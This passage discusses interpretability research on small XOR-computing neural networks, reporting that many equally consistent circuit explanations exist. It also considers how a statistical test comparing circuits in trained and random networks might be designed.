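Even if an explanation method did clearly better on trained networks than on random ones, that wouldn't show that its explanation is the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't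 both true, or by checking whether only the first is true or only the second is.

In one study, researchers searched a network for circuits, meaning parts that give the same answers alone as the full network does. They found 85 that did so perfectly. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical operations, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where interchange interventions worked every time. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

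As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Every network in this size comparison had more than one interpretation. Training networks to compute more logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions, presumably because it left fewer spare units.

All these counts come from trained networks, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the study as evidence about random networks too. An untrained baseline wouldn't help researchers choose between the explanations, because a random network is unlikely to compute XOR and all 85 circuits would outperform it.

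*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies a set of hypothesis tests by Shi and colleagues (2024) as the closest existing work to a test of circuits against randomized computation. Applying the Monte Carlo test from the start of the comparison between trained and random networks to circuits requires a careful choice of statistic. Circuit error measures how often a circuit disagrees with the network it came from. If a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, a nearly empty circuit can reproduce that output and get a perfect score. The statistic should therefore also require the circuit to perform the task, or at least to respond differently to different inputs.
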